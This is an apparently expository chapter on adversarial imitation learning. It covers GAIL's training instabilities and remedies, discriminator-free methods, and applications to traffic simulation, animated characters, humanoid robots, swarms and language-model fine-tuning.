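Practising in the environment lets an adversarial learner improve on a fixed set of demonstrations, but it also makes training harder to control. Papers use the word "instability" for several different problems:

- The policy and the discriminator can keep reacting to each other's latest change, so performance rises and falls instead of settling.
- The discriminator can become so accurate that everything the policy does earns nearly the same reward.
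- The reward can favour long runs or short ones, whatever the policy does in them.
- Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their random choices, can produce very different policies.

A remedy for one of these may do nothing for another, or make it worse.

### Two players going round in circles

Oscillation doesn't need neural networks. Suppose one player picks a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ as small as possible, while the other picks $y$ to make it as large as possible. When both numbers are zero, neither player can gain by moving. From anywhere else, if both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, the new values are

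$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring and adding gives $x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$, so every step takes the players further from the solution. With $\eta = 0.1$, they circle it about one and a half times in 100 steps, and their distance from it grows by a factor of $1.01^{50}$, or 1.64.

Taking a thousand smaller steps of size 0.01 moves the players about as far in total, but their distance from the equilibrium grows by only 5%. If the players take turns, as GAIL's two networks do, they circle the equilibrium at a roughly constant distance and never reach it.

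Damping works better. If the second player instead maximises $xy - \tfrac{k}{2}y^2$, the extra term pulls $y$ towards zero, its equilibrium value. With $k=1$ and the original step size, 100 simultaneous steps bring the players to about 1% of their starting distance from equilibrium.

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea from control theory to the discriminator. It subtracts $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$ from the discriminator's objective, which pulls the discriminator's output towards one half, the value it should have once the policy matches the expert.

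Their analysis also finds a flaw in GAIL's objective. Once the policy matches the expert, only the entropy term still affects it, and that term rewards randomness, which pushes the policy away from the expert. For example, if the pilot passes a tree on the left 70% of the time and the entropy weight $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best policy under GAIL's objective goes left about 67% of the time. This bias is steady rather than oscillating, and it disappears when $\lambda$ is zero, as it was on eight of Ho and Ermon's nine tasks.

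Correcting the bias would require a second damping term for the policy, and computing that term requires the expert's action probabilities. The learner is trying to learn those probabilities, so the practical version of C-GAIL damps only the discriminator. Luo and colleagues prove that training with both terms converges in a one-step version of the problem if it starts close enough to the solution, but they don't prove convergence for the practical version.

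It still worked well in simulation. The table compares it with plain GAIL and cloning:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL with damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,408 ± 110 | 1,937 ± 227 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,465 ± 162 | 3,465 ± 151 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Hopper | 2,631 ± 19 | 2,830 ± 265 | 2,579 ± 85 | 2,636 ± 8 |
| Swimmer | 298 ± 1 | 298 ± 1 | 295 ± 3 | 298 ± 0 |
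| Walker | 2,631 ± 112 | 2,672 ± 95 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |

(Average total rewards, with standard deviations.)

Damping raised the average by less than 5% on every task except Ant, but it cut the spread by a factor of roughly five to ten on the four tasks where GAIL varied most. Damping also reduced the swings during training when added to a more recent variant of GAIL, by a factor of more than three on Walker and about ten on Ant. Luo and colleagues didn't measure mode coverage, which varied widely between seeds when a conditional GAN learned toy problems.

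### A discriminator that is too accurate

Suppose the pilot always steers at −1 in some state, while the learner's commands range from −0.9 to 0.5. A discriminator with a sharp boundary at −0.95 would classify every command correctly, but it would give −0.9 and 0.5 the same reward, close to zero, so the reward wouldn't indicate that −0.9 is much better.

A gradient penalty prevents sharp boundaries. It adds a term to the discriminator's loss when the slope of the discriminator's output with respect to its input differs from a target such as 1. Suppose the log-odds $\ell$ (the logarithm of $D/(1-D)$) are 1 at the pilot's command and fall by 1 for each unit of steering away from it. GAIL's reward is then 1.24 for a steering command of −0.9 and 0.47 for a command of 0.5, so the learner can improve in small steps. Spectral normalisation has a similar effect because it limits how much each layer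 can enlarge the difference between two inputs.

Some researchers keep adversarial training short. In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) first train a policy by another method, then add ten rounds with a discriminator, using a low learning rate and a cap on the size of each update. They worry that longer training would make the policy forget what it had learned.

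### Rewards that favour long or short runs

Because GAIL's original reward is always positive, pointless extra steps can increase the learner's total reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states. The expert goes from A to B and from B to the goal, where the run ends. The learner goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal.

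Steps from A to B make up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so the optimal $D$ there is one half and the reward is 0.69. Steps from B to the goal make up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so $D$ is two thirds and the reward is 1.10. Stepping back from B to A gives zero reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the learner has no incentive to stop going back.

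The same bias helped the learner on Hopper, a survival task in which a run ends when the robot falls. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of one half, so every step earned a reward of 0.69 whatever the robot did. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations, and it outperformed behavioural cloning. A good GAIL score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

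The bias comes from treating everything after the end of a run as worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues instead add an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the run ends and never leaves. The discriminator assigns this state a reward like any other. If that reward is also 0.69 per step, reaching the goal is worth 69 at the moment of arrival. The detour delays arrival by two steps, which reduces its value by 1.35, more than the 0.66 that the detour gains.

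On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, GAIL's original reward failed completely without the absorbing state, even with 600 human demonstrations. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which includes the absorbing state, learned quickly. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it also needs the absorbing state, because early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's. Most rewards are then negative, and the learner can do better by ending the run.

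### Reusing old runs

GAIL discards its practice runs after each update, which is partly why it needed 25 million steps on Hopper. DAC keeps them in a *replay buffer* and trains both networks on samples from it, which cut the practice needed about tenfold on average. A buffer should also steady the discriminator, because its training data change slowly and still include the mistakes of earlier policies. Abbeel and Ng's classifier trained against all earlier policies for the same reason.

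But a discriminator trained this way compares the expert with a mixture of every policy so far, rather than with the current policy alone. Suppose half the buffer comes from an old policy that went left 50% of the time, and the other half from the current policy. To make the buffer match a pilot who goes left 70% of the time, the current policy would have to go left 90% of the time. Reweighting the samples would correct this in principle, but the weights are hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without them.

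AILBoost, from Chang, Huang and colleagues' *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024), keeps all its policies and returns their mixture as the final policy, picking one at random at the start of each run. In the example, choosing equally between the 50% policy and the 90% policy gives the intended 70% left turns. Each new policy enters with a fixed weight $\alpha$, the older weights are multiplied by $1-\alpha$, and the discriminator trains on data weighted in the same way. The method is based on boosting, which combines many weak models into a strong one.

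On five simulated control tasks, AILBoost consistently matched the expert with a single demonstration and outperformed DAC overall, though Chang and colleagues used only three seeds. The balance between its two networks still mattered, since too few discriminator updates generally hurt performance and too many policy updates per discriminator update slowed learning.

### Doing without a discriminator

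Another approach is to remove the opponent. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the fact that in maximum entropy reinforcement learning, a single function determines both the policy and the reward. That function is the expected future reward, $Q(s,a)$, here with a bonus for later randomness. From it,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

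Training then has only one function to adjust:

$$\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\phi(r(s,a))\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)]$$

The first term raises the reward for what the expert did, and the second stops $Q$ from rising everywhere. The function $\phi$ depends on the choice of divergence. For a one-step task with $\phi(r)=r$, the objective is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so maximising it is behaviour cloning.

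Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$, so it has a single peak and can be maximised without an adversary. The proof assumes that $Q$ is a table with a free value for every state and action, rather than a neural network. With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral that is too hard to compute, so IQ-Learn needs a separate policy network, and the two networks again depend on each other. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) adds that the objective can be far from smooth, so IQ-Learn relies heavily on regularising both the policy and $Q$.

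IQ-Learn's results are mixed. On Atari games, Garg and colleagues report that it scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods with a third as much interaction with the environment. In Chang and colleagues' tests, it failed completely to learn to make a humanoid stand from one demonstration, a task that AILBoost learned.

ValueDICE, the method from *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, does away with the separate reward and the reinforcement learning step. It starts from the reverse KL divergence and rewrites it so that the learner's own visits cancel out along each run:

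$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a) - \gamma \mathbb{E}[\nu(s',a')]}\Big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0 \sim \pi}[\nu(s_0,a_0)]$$

This needs only demonstrations and starting states, but it is still a game, now between the policy and $\nu$. The logarithm around the average also biases estimates made from samples. If the exponent is 0 for half the data and 4 for the other half, the true value of the first term is 3.3, but single-sample estimates average 2. Larger batches shrink this bias without removing it. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) list it among several faults they try to fix in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*. Chang and colleagues point out that the estimate is also biased if the environment is random. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with demonstrations from several kinds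 of trained expert, and found that it was sensitive to the kind of expert and sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, trace part of IQ-Learn's instability to unlimited rewards. IQ-Learn's theory penalises large rewards only on the expert's data. Where the expert rarely goes, the penalty has almost no force, and the optimal reward can be hugely negative. Penalising them on the learner's data as well, which IQ-Learn's own code already did for continuous control, changes the optimal reward to

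$$r^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. This never leaves the range from $-1/c$ to $1/c$. With $c=1$, a state-action pair that the expert visits a hundredth as often as the learner gets a reward of −49.5 under the first penalty and −0.98 under the second.

Because the rewards are bounded, $Q$ is bounded too. With a discount factor of 0.99, it must lie between −100 and 100. LS-IQ clips its targets to that range, which prevents errors in the estimates from growing without limit. It also sets the target for every expert action to the maximum. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify this step only by intuition, but it improved performance significantly.

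LS-IQ also corrects how IQ-Learn values the end of a run. IQ-Learn assumes that everything after the end has zero value, and it didn't consistently reach the goal in a small navigation task with a forbidden area. The agent solved the task when LS-IQ gave a fixed reward to the absorbing state, which the agent enters when a run ends. Kostrikov and colleagues had found a similar formula much less stable in DAC, perhaps because DAC's rewards keep changing while those in LS-IQ are fixed.

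### The 2021 ablation

There were so many remedies that it was hard to know which ones mattered. Orsini and colleagues implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrator. For each option, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best score someone could expect after trying 13 random settings of everything else. Their results therefore show how well an option can perform with tuning, but not how often an untuned run fails.

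The absorbing state was crucial in tasks where episodes varied in length. Without it, GAIL's original reward did much better than the alternatives on those tasks because it favoured survival. Adding the absorbing state removed that advantage.

Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the four easier walking and running tasks with no regulariser, although earlier work had concluded that methods with a replay buffer need a gradient penalty. On harder tasks, spectral normalisation was best overall, but dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty. An unregularised discriminator learned best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which suggests that slow learning can itself keep a discriminator from becoming too accurate.

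Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning method, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Most papers had tested only on demonstrations from trained programs. Human demonstrations worked better with smaller discriminators and more regularisation, and in a door-opening task, it was better to hide the human's actions from the discriminator.

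### Searching for a reward function

The rewards in these comparisons all came from people working through the mathematics of divergences. Chirra and colleagues automated the search in 2025. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received pairs of existing reward functions as code, along with their results, and wrote new ones. Each candidate trained a policy on a simplified version of Space Invaders, and the best ones, those whose policies came closest to the expert in Wasserstein distance, went into the next round. The search tested 200 candidates in three hours and settled on

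$$r(\ell) = \tfrac12\, \sigma(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell) + 1\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Compared with GAIL, the best of the established rewards, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the normalised score by 12.5%. It also did better than the older rewards on most measures in games and control tasks that had played no part in the search.

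Chirra and colleagues attribute this to the function's S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. In their runs, nearly random behaviour had a log-ratio of around −2. GAIL gives such behaviour a reward of 0.13, which is 18% of its reward for matching the expert exactly. With the new reward, the proportion is less than 1%, so poor behaviour adds little noise to the learning signal.

The new reward's advantage over GAIL depended on the regulariser. Across three games, the new reward scored 0.80 against GAIL's 0.32 with spectral normalisation, but GAIL scored higher with no regulariser (0.85 against 0.80) and with an entropy bonus for the discriminator (0.73 against 0.61). The new reward is never negative, so it still favours long runs, and the game runs varied in length.

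As further evidence of stability, Chirra and colleagues show that the new reward produced less random policies, close to those trained on the true reward. This is a good sign when the expert is a single trained program, but when the expert is a pilot who passes the tree on either side, the same drop in randomness could be mode collapse.

### A steady loss and a poor player

A discriminator's accuracy can settle just above 50%, which would probably please an engineer training a GAN, even when the policy plays badly. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) reports such a case on a benchmark based on Klask, a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. A round also ends if a player's peg falls into a goal.

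A GAIL policy was trained in a simulator for about 5 million steps, with several safeguards, including freezing the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's data passed 75%. The discriminator's loss settled at about 0.68 and its accuracy at 55–60%, close to the 0.69 and 50% of a discriminator that guesses at random. Yet the policy drifted passively towards the centre. Playing against itself, it scored slightly more goals per round than a cloned policy (0.116 against 0.102), but it also ended more rounds with a peg in a goal (20% against 16%).

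Sohm and colleagues then tested what the discriminator had learned. They took recorded expert moves, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and scored each version again. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had correctly learned that experts stay near the ball. But its output ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. With GAIL's original reward, this would give between 0.69 and 0.74 per step, and the policy didn't learn to exploit the difference.

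The paper does not conclude that the narrow range caused the poor play, because the comparison had another flaw. The expert program's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while GAIL's policy could go up to 1.0 and commanded exactly that speed on 99.65% of steps. If the discriminator received the raw speeds, a simple speed threshold would have identified nearly all of the policy's moves. In that case, its accuracy of 55–60% means that the discriminator was weak or restrained, not that the policy resembled the expert.

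A steady loss near chance can therefore mean either that the policy matches the expert or that the discriminator has missed obvious differences. Damping makes these cases harder to tell apart because it is designed to pull the discriminator's output towards one half. One check is to train a new discriminator from scratch on the finished policy, without restraints, and see whether it does better. Another is to directly compare the states that the policy and the expert visit. Luo and colleagues did this and found that damping more than halved the Wasserstein distance to the expert's states on all five of their tasks.

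The GAIL result comes from a single trained policy, so it doesn't show how much the outcome varies between seeds. An experiment by Sohm and colleagues, which used ordinary reinforcement learning with goals as the only reward, suggests that results could vary a lot even without a discriminator. Two of the five runs that started from random weights ended about half their rounds with a peg in a goal, while the other three did so in 18% to 29% of rounds. None of the five runs that started from a cloned policy went above 24%. Some of the variation between GAIL runs may likewise come from GAIL's reinforcement learning step.

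Cloning can also reduce its training loss without improving play. Sohm and colleagues trained clones on 80,000, 250,000, 1 million and 5 million steps of the expert program's play, with five seeds for each amount. As the data increased, the share of variance in the expert's actions that the clones could predict rose from 44% to 67%, but their results in play stayed about 0.015 goals per round below the expert's. They attribute the plateau to compounding error, though they tried only one small network. They also ran the clone trained on the most data on the physical game, against a human. It engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert program and was slower to get back to it after losing contact.

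## Driving simulators, animated characters and robots

Adversarial imitation needs a lot of practice, so people have mostly used it where a simulator makes practice easy. Traffic was one of the first large applications. Discriminators have since become more common in training animated characters and walking robots.

### Human drivers on a Los Angeles highway

Developers of self-driving cars test them in simulated traffic because road tests are expensive and can be dangerous. The simulations are useful only if the simulated drivers behave like people. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a series of attempts to train such drivers with GAIL.

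Bhattacharyya and colleagues used data covering 45 minutes of driving on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101, in traffic ranging from light to fully congested. The simulator replays the recorded traffic but lets the learned policy drive one of the cars. They measured how far that car's position, speed and lane offset differed from those of the human driver it replaced. They also recorded how often it collided, braked hard or left the road.

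Cloned policies were competitive over short stretches, but their errors grew with time. Only GAIL's policies and a driver that followed hand-written rules stayed on the road for long. One of the cloned models used a mixture of Gaussians, while GAIL's policies used a single Gaussian, so GAIL's lead can't come from representing more modes. Practice in the simulator is the more likely reason. Giving the policy a memory of earlier observations helped GAIL but generally not cloning.

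The replayed cars couldn't react to the car being tested, which may explain why the rule-based driver, designed never to collide, collided about as often as the best GAIL policy. When the researchers put a policy trained in one car into many cars at once, its performance quickly deteriorated. Their multi-agent version, PS-GAIL, trains one shared policy in up to 100 cars at a time, and its performance deteriorated much more slowly as the number of cars grew.

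A further version, RAIL, penalizes collisions and leaving the road by subtracting from the discriminator's reward, and penalizes hard braking half as much. It reduced all three and followed the recorded drivers most closely. GAIL's divergence doesn't treat a crash as worse than any other departure from the data, so it makes sense to add the rules of the road separately. But real drivers sometimes brake hard, and plain GAIL already did so too rarely, so penalizing it can make the simulated driver safer but less realistic.

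The last experiment used simulated drivers with four styles, including aggressive and passive. Plain GAIL kept to a driver's style for about 10 seconds, then drifted towards an average driver. A variant of InfoGAIL that infers its latent code from the driver's preceding behaviour stayed accurate the longest. Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute the drift to GAIL being mode-seeking, but a mode-seeking learner should settle on one style instead of averaging them. Plain GAIL had no latent code to preserve the style, so the only evidence of it was in the car's speed and spacing, and small errors in these could gradually erase that evidence.

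### Current traffic benchmarks

Researchers compare recent traffic models on a benchmark from the self-driving car company Waymo. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, a model receives one second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 versions of what every car, pedestrian and cyclist does over the next eight seconds. For features such as speed and distance to the nearest object, the scoring program estimates a distribution from the 32 versions and calculates how likely the real outcome is under that distribution.

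The score is therefore a likelihood estimated from samples, so a model can be scored without computing any probabilities itself. It also penalises missing modes. If a driver turned left and none of the 32 versions contains a left turn, the real outcome gets a low likelihood.

In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) compare their own model with earlier ones. AutoWorld is a diffusion model, so its training is likelihood-based. SMART and TrajTok predict the next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues class DecompGAIL, a multi-agent version of GAIL, as post-training, meaning that it refines an already trained model. *RLFTSim* (2026) also refines an existing model, but uses the benchmark's own realism score as the reward.

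| Model | Overall realism | Interactions | Distance from real paths (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.8143 | 1.31 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.8152 | 1.42 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.8129 | 1.33 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.8116 | 1.32 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.8089 | 1.39 |

(Higher is better in the first two columns. The last gives the average distance for the closest of the simulated versions.)

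AutoWorld's lead over DecompGAIL is too small to mean much. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.3985 for traffic that moves at constant velocity. AutoWorld also learns from raw laser scans, and removing the part of the model that uses them lowered its score by 0.027 in a separate test, far more than any gap in the table. DecompGAIL had the best interaction score, which fits the idea that training on a model's own behaviour helps it react to other drivers. DecompGAIL's closest simulated path was farther from the real one than AutoWorld's, so it may cover the possible futures less well.

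Likelihood-based models are therefore slightly ahead, and adversarial training remains competitive as a final stage. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* likewise reports that the top leaderboard entries are mostly imitation models that predict movement tokens or train on their own simulated driving. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard still accepts entries.

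A high realism score doesn't guarantee careful driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving scored 0.755 for realism but had more collisions than policies trained mostly by driving among copies of themselves, which scored 0.725.

### Cloning and a GAIL-style loss under attack

Adversarial imitation exposes a policy to its own mistakes during training, so it might tolerate faulty inputs better than cloning does. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on data from three road junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the car's next 20 positions.

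The "adversarial attacks" of the title have nothing to do with a discriminator. They are small changes to the input, chosen to increase the model's error as much as possible. The stronger attack adjusts the input in ten steps and can change each number by at most 0.05. Here are the resulting errors in the last predicted position, in metres:

| Model | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Average |
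|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 5.30 | 7.99 | 5.88 | 6.39 |
| Cloning, transformer | 6.80 | 5.36 | 6.81 | 6.32 |
| GAIL-style | 5.85 | 7.97 | 5.27 | 6.36 |

Without an attack, every model's error was below 0.1 metres. Under attack, the ranking of the models reversed from one junction to the next, and their average errors were almost equal. A weaker, single-step attack caused errors of about 1.9 metres for every model, except that the GAIL-style model was off by nearly 3 metres at the second junction.

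Mohan and colleagues conclude that an adversarial imitation loss doesn't by itself make a policy robust. That is a fair conclusion from these numbers, but they are weak evidence about GAIL. The GAIL-style model trained only on recordings, with a discriminator's loss added to an ordinary cloning loss, so it was closer to the conditional GANs described earlier. It never practised driving, and its predictions never steered the car during the tests, so it had no chance to recover from a mistake.

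The attacks were also stronger than they appear from the limit of 0.05, because the inputs have different units. Moving another car by 0.05 metres is trivial, but if lane curvature is measured per metre, a change of 0.05 turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

### Adversarial Motion Priors

Researchers can usually work out a driver's actions from driving data, but they often can't recover the actions behind recorded human movement. Motion capture records the positions of an actor's joints over time but not the muscle forces that moved them, so an animator who wants a physically simulated character to walk like the actor has no actions to clone.

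A common alternative, motion tracking, rewards the character for matching the recorded pose at each moment. This works well for one clip, but with many clips the system needs a way to choose which one the character should follow, and a character crossing new terrain can't follow any of them exactly. Writing a reward for the style itself is even harder. Animators have tried rewarding symmetry and low effort, but these rewards don't specify a particular style, such as a stealthy walk.

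Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, use a discriminator to supply the missing reward. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors. The programmer specifies *what* the character should do with a simple task reward, such as one for moving in a given direction, and provides motion clips to show *how* it should move. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The character attempts the task in a physics simulator and receives the task reward.
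2. The discriminator receives each pair of successive states, $s$ and $s'$, described by features such as joint angles and velocities. It gives the pair a score, $D(s,s')$.
3. The program converts this score into a style reward and adds it to the task reward.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy to increase the total.
5. The discriminator trains to output 1 for pairs from the clips and −1 for pairs from the character, including older ones from a replay buffer.

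The rewards are

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - \tfrac14 (D(s,s') - 1)^2\big], \qquad r = \tfrac12 r_{\text{task}} + \tfrac12 r_{\text{style}}$$

If a movement is equally common in the clips and in the character's behaviour, the optimal discriminator outputs $D=0$ and the style reward is 0.75. If a movement never occurs in the clips, the optimal output is $D=-1$ and the style reward is zero. The discriminator compares only states, so the clips don't need to include the actor's actions. The character learns its own actions by practising, typically for 100 to 300 million steps.

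In one task, the character had to move at a requested speed. It trained on 434 seconds of unlabelled clips of walking, jogging and running. It learned to walk at about 1 metre per second, jog at 2.5 and run at 4.5, and achieved 90% of the maximum task reward. With only walking clips it achieved 46%, and with only running clips 63%. Another character learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although each clip showed only one of the two actions.

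The punching example works because the discriminator receives only two successive states at a time, so the character can join pieces of different clips. The InfoGAIL paper attributes GAIL's blend of overtaking on the left and on the right to the same limited input. Recombining fragments is useful when the task determines the right combination, but harmful when the aim is to copy whole sequences faithfully.

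Motion tracking is still more precise for copying a single clip. Its average error was lower than AMP's on 18 of 20 motions. For walking, its error was 1.8 centimetres, compared with 3.0 for AMP. When AMP had to learn a front flip, the character shuffled forwards to avoid falling instead of flipping.

### Collapse onto a few motions

Peng and colleagues warn that AMP is susceptible to mode collapse. When trained on a large and varied set of clips, the policy tends to copy a small subset and ignore others that might suit the task better.

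The reward formula shows why the discriminator may not prevent this. Suppose half the clips show walking and half running, and the character only walks. An optimal discriminator then gives walking a style reward of 0.56 and running a reward of 1. After weighting, running earns an extra 0.22 per step, which is outweighed if the task reward favours walking by more than that. The character also has to learn to run before it can collect the extra reward.

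*ASE* (2022) gives the character a latent code that selects among skills it can reuse in many tasks, but reports that training is still prone to mode collapse. *PADL* (2023) gives the code to the discriminator as well, as Wang and colleagues did with their autoencoder. Each clip has its own code, and the discriminator, given a clip's code, also learns to reject movements from every other clip. This encourages the policy to learn every clip, which the paper says can greatly reduce mode collapse. A second network converts a user's written requests for skills into codes.

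### Humanoid robots

In *Push the Limit*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-metre humanoid robot to stand, turn on the spot, walk and run, using 268 seconds of human motion capture adapted to its body. They used a separate discriminator for each skill. After training in simulation, the robot ran 100 metres on an athletics track in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second, with no further training on the hardware.

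To test the need for four discriminators, Huang and colleagues trained a second policy with a single one for all the skills. In simulation, it could still stand, walk and run, but it barely turned on the spot:

| | Turning speed (radians per second) | Time with both feet on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 33% |
| Four discriminators | 0.59 | 32% |
| One shared discriminator | 0.08 | 97% |

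(The target speed is the command given to the robot, and the target for its feet comes from the human recordings.)

A shared discriminator checks whether a movement resembles *any* of the recorded skills. Standing still is one of them, so a robot told to turn could stand still with little loss of style reward. Correct turning earned about 0.03 more reward per step than not turning, compared with at least 0.10 more when turning had its own discriminator. The reward still favoured turning in both cases, so the shared version collapsed because the policy failed to learn the best behaviour.

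The discriminators' style reward had a weight of 20%, and Huang and colleagues attribute the robot's straight-line sprinting speed mainly to their other rewards and to a training schedule that gradually raised the requested speed. At still higher speeds, the gait departed from the human recordings, and the robot began to lower its body and swing its arms excessively.

Other recent humanoid projects adapt the discriminator to the task. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses 90 clips of people dodging and a separate discriminator for each of four escape directions. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the discriminator physical quantities such as momentum and contact forces instead of the usual joint movements, and its reference data come from an optimisation program instead of human recordings. Compared with AMP, the robot withstood pushes 16.7% stronger at an 80% success rate and recovered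 in about half the time. Depending on its input features, a discriminator can therefore be used to train a robot's balance as well as how its movement looks.

*Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (An, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes growing interest in diffusion-based cloning for robot hands, and lists training instability, mode collapse and sensitivity to settings among GAIL's drawbacks. The interest in cloning may be partly because recordings of a person operating a robot hand remotely include the robot's actions, which cloning can use directly.

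### A robot swarm

A discriminator can also judge the behaviour of a whole group. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) trained one policy to control three small wheeled robots. Each robot acts on its own sensor readings, while the discriminator receives measurements of the swarm, such as average speed and how far apart the robots are. Some demonstrations came from people giving commands like "come" and "leave" in a simulator, and others from policies trained on a known reward.

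GAIL matched the demonstrations when the robots had to stand still or drive at full speed. Its failures on the other four tasks had different causes:

- **Holding a speed of 0.1 metres per second.** The robots stopped and started at random and ended up no better than untrained ones. Kraus and Kuckling couldn't explain this. The discriminator received the average speed, so it had the information needed to reject this behaviour.
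- **Foraging between two zones.** The robots moved faster than before training but reached the zones only by accident. The discriminator could easily tell them from the demonstrators, which left the policy with almost no useful reward. Policies trained on the true reward also did poorly, so the robots may have had too little information to navigate.
- **Gathering together.** The human operators gathered the robots quickly and then left them standing for most of the 51-second recording. GAIL mainly copied the standing. It did well with demonstrations from trained policies, in which the robots usually kept moving.
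- **Spreading out.** The learned policies were only slightly better than random ones. The robots couldn't detect each other beyond 2 metres, while the human operator could see the whole arena. One policy learned to gather instead.

In the human demonstrations, the robots drove straight until they hit a wall, then turned on the spot. The learned full-speed policies instead steered in curves to avoid the walls, which scored better but copied the demonstrations less faithfully.

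Kraus and Kuckling then ran every task except foraging on real robots. The behaviours remained recognisable, except in the case of the policy that had learned to gather instead of spreading out. A safety system that stopped the robots before collisions changed some results, and it may have helped them hold the target speed better than in simulation. Although the demonstrations included actions, the study has no cloning baseline, so it can't show whether a simpler method would have copied these behaviours better.

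## Language and image models trained against a discriminator

Adversarial imitation also applies to language models. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the expert is the person or stronger model that wrote the example answers. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each example answer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that SFT is behaviour cloning and minimises the forward KL divergence.

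A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The environment only appends the token to the text, so training the model requires no simulator.

Like the three-button drone, a language model outputs a probability for every option, so it doesn't suffer from mode averaging. The usual argument for adversarial training is that errors compound, because SFT trains the model on the expert's text, but in use it has to continue its own. Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning doesn't grow with length, but Zeng and colleagues note that it assumes the training loss is minimised exactly, which isn't possible for large networks.

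### Getting the signal back through text

Tokens are discrete, so the discriminator's gradient can't pass through the choice of a token. Most methods therefore use the discriminator's output as a reward.

A common choice of algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the discriminator gives them scores $R_i$, and each answer's advantage is

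$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last one less. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the advantages, so the discriminator only has to compare answers to the same prompt.

### Self-play fine-tuning

In each round of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), published in 2024, the model generates its own answer $y'$ to every prompt $x$ in the training data. It then trains to raise the probability of the example answer $y$ relative to $y'$. SPIN needs no separate discriminator or reinforcement learning step.

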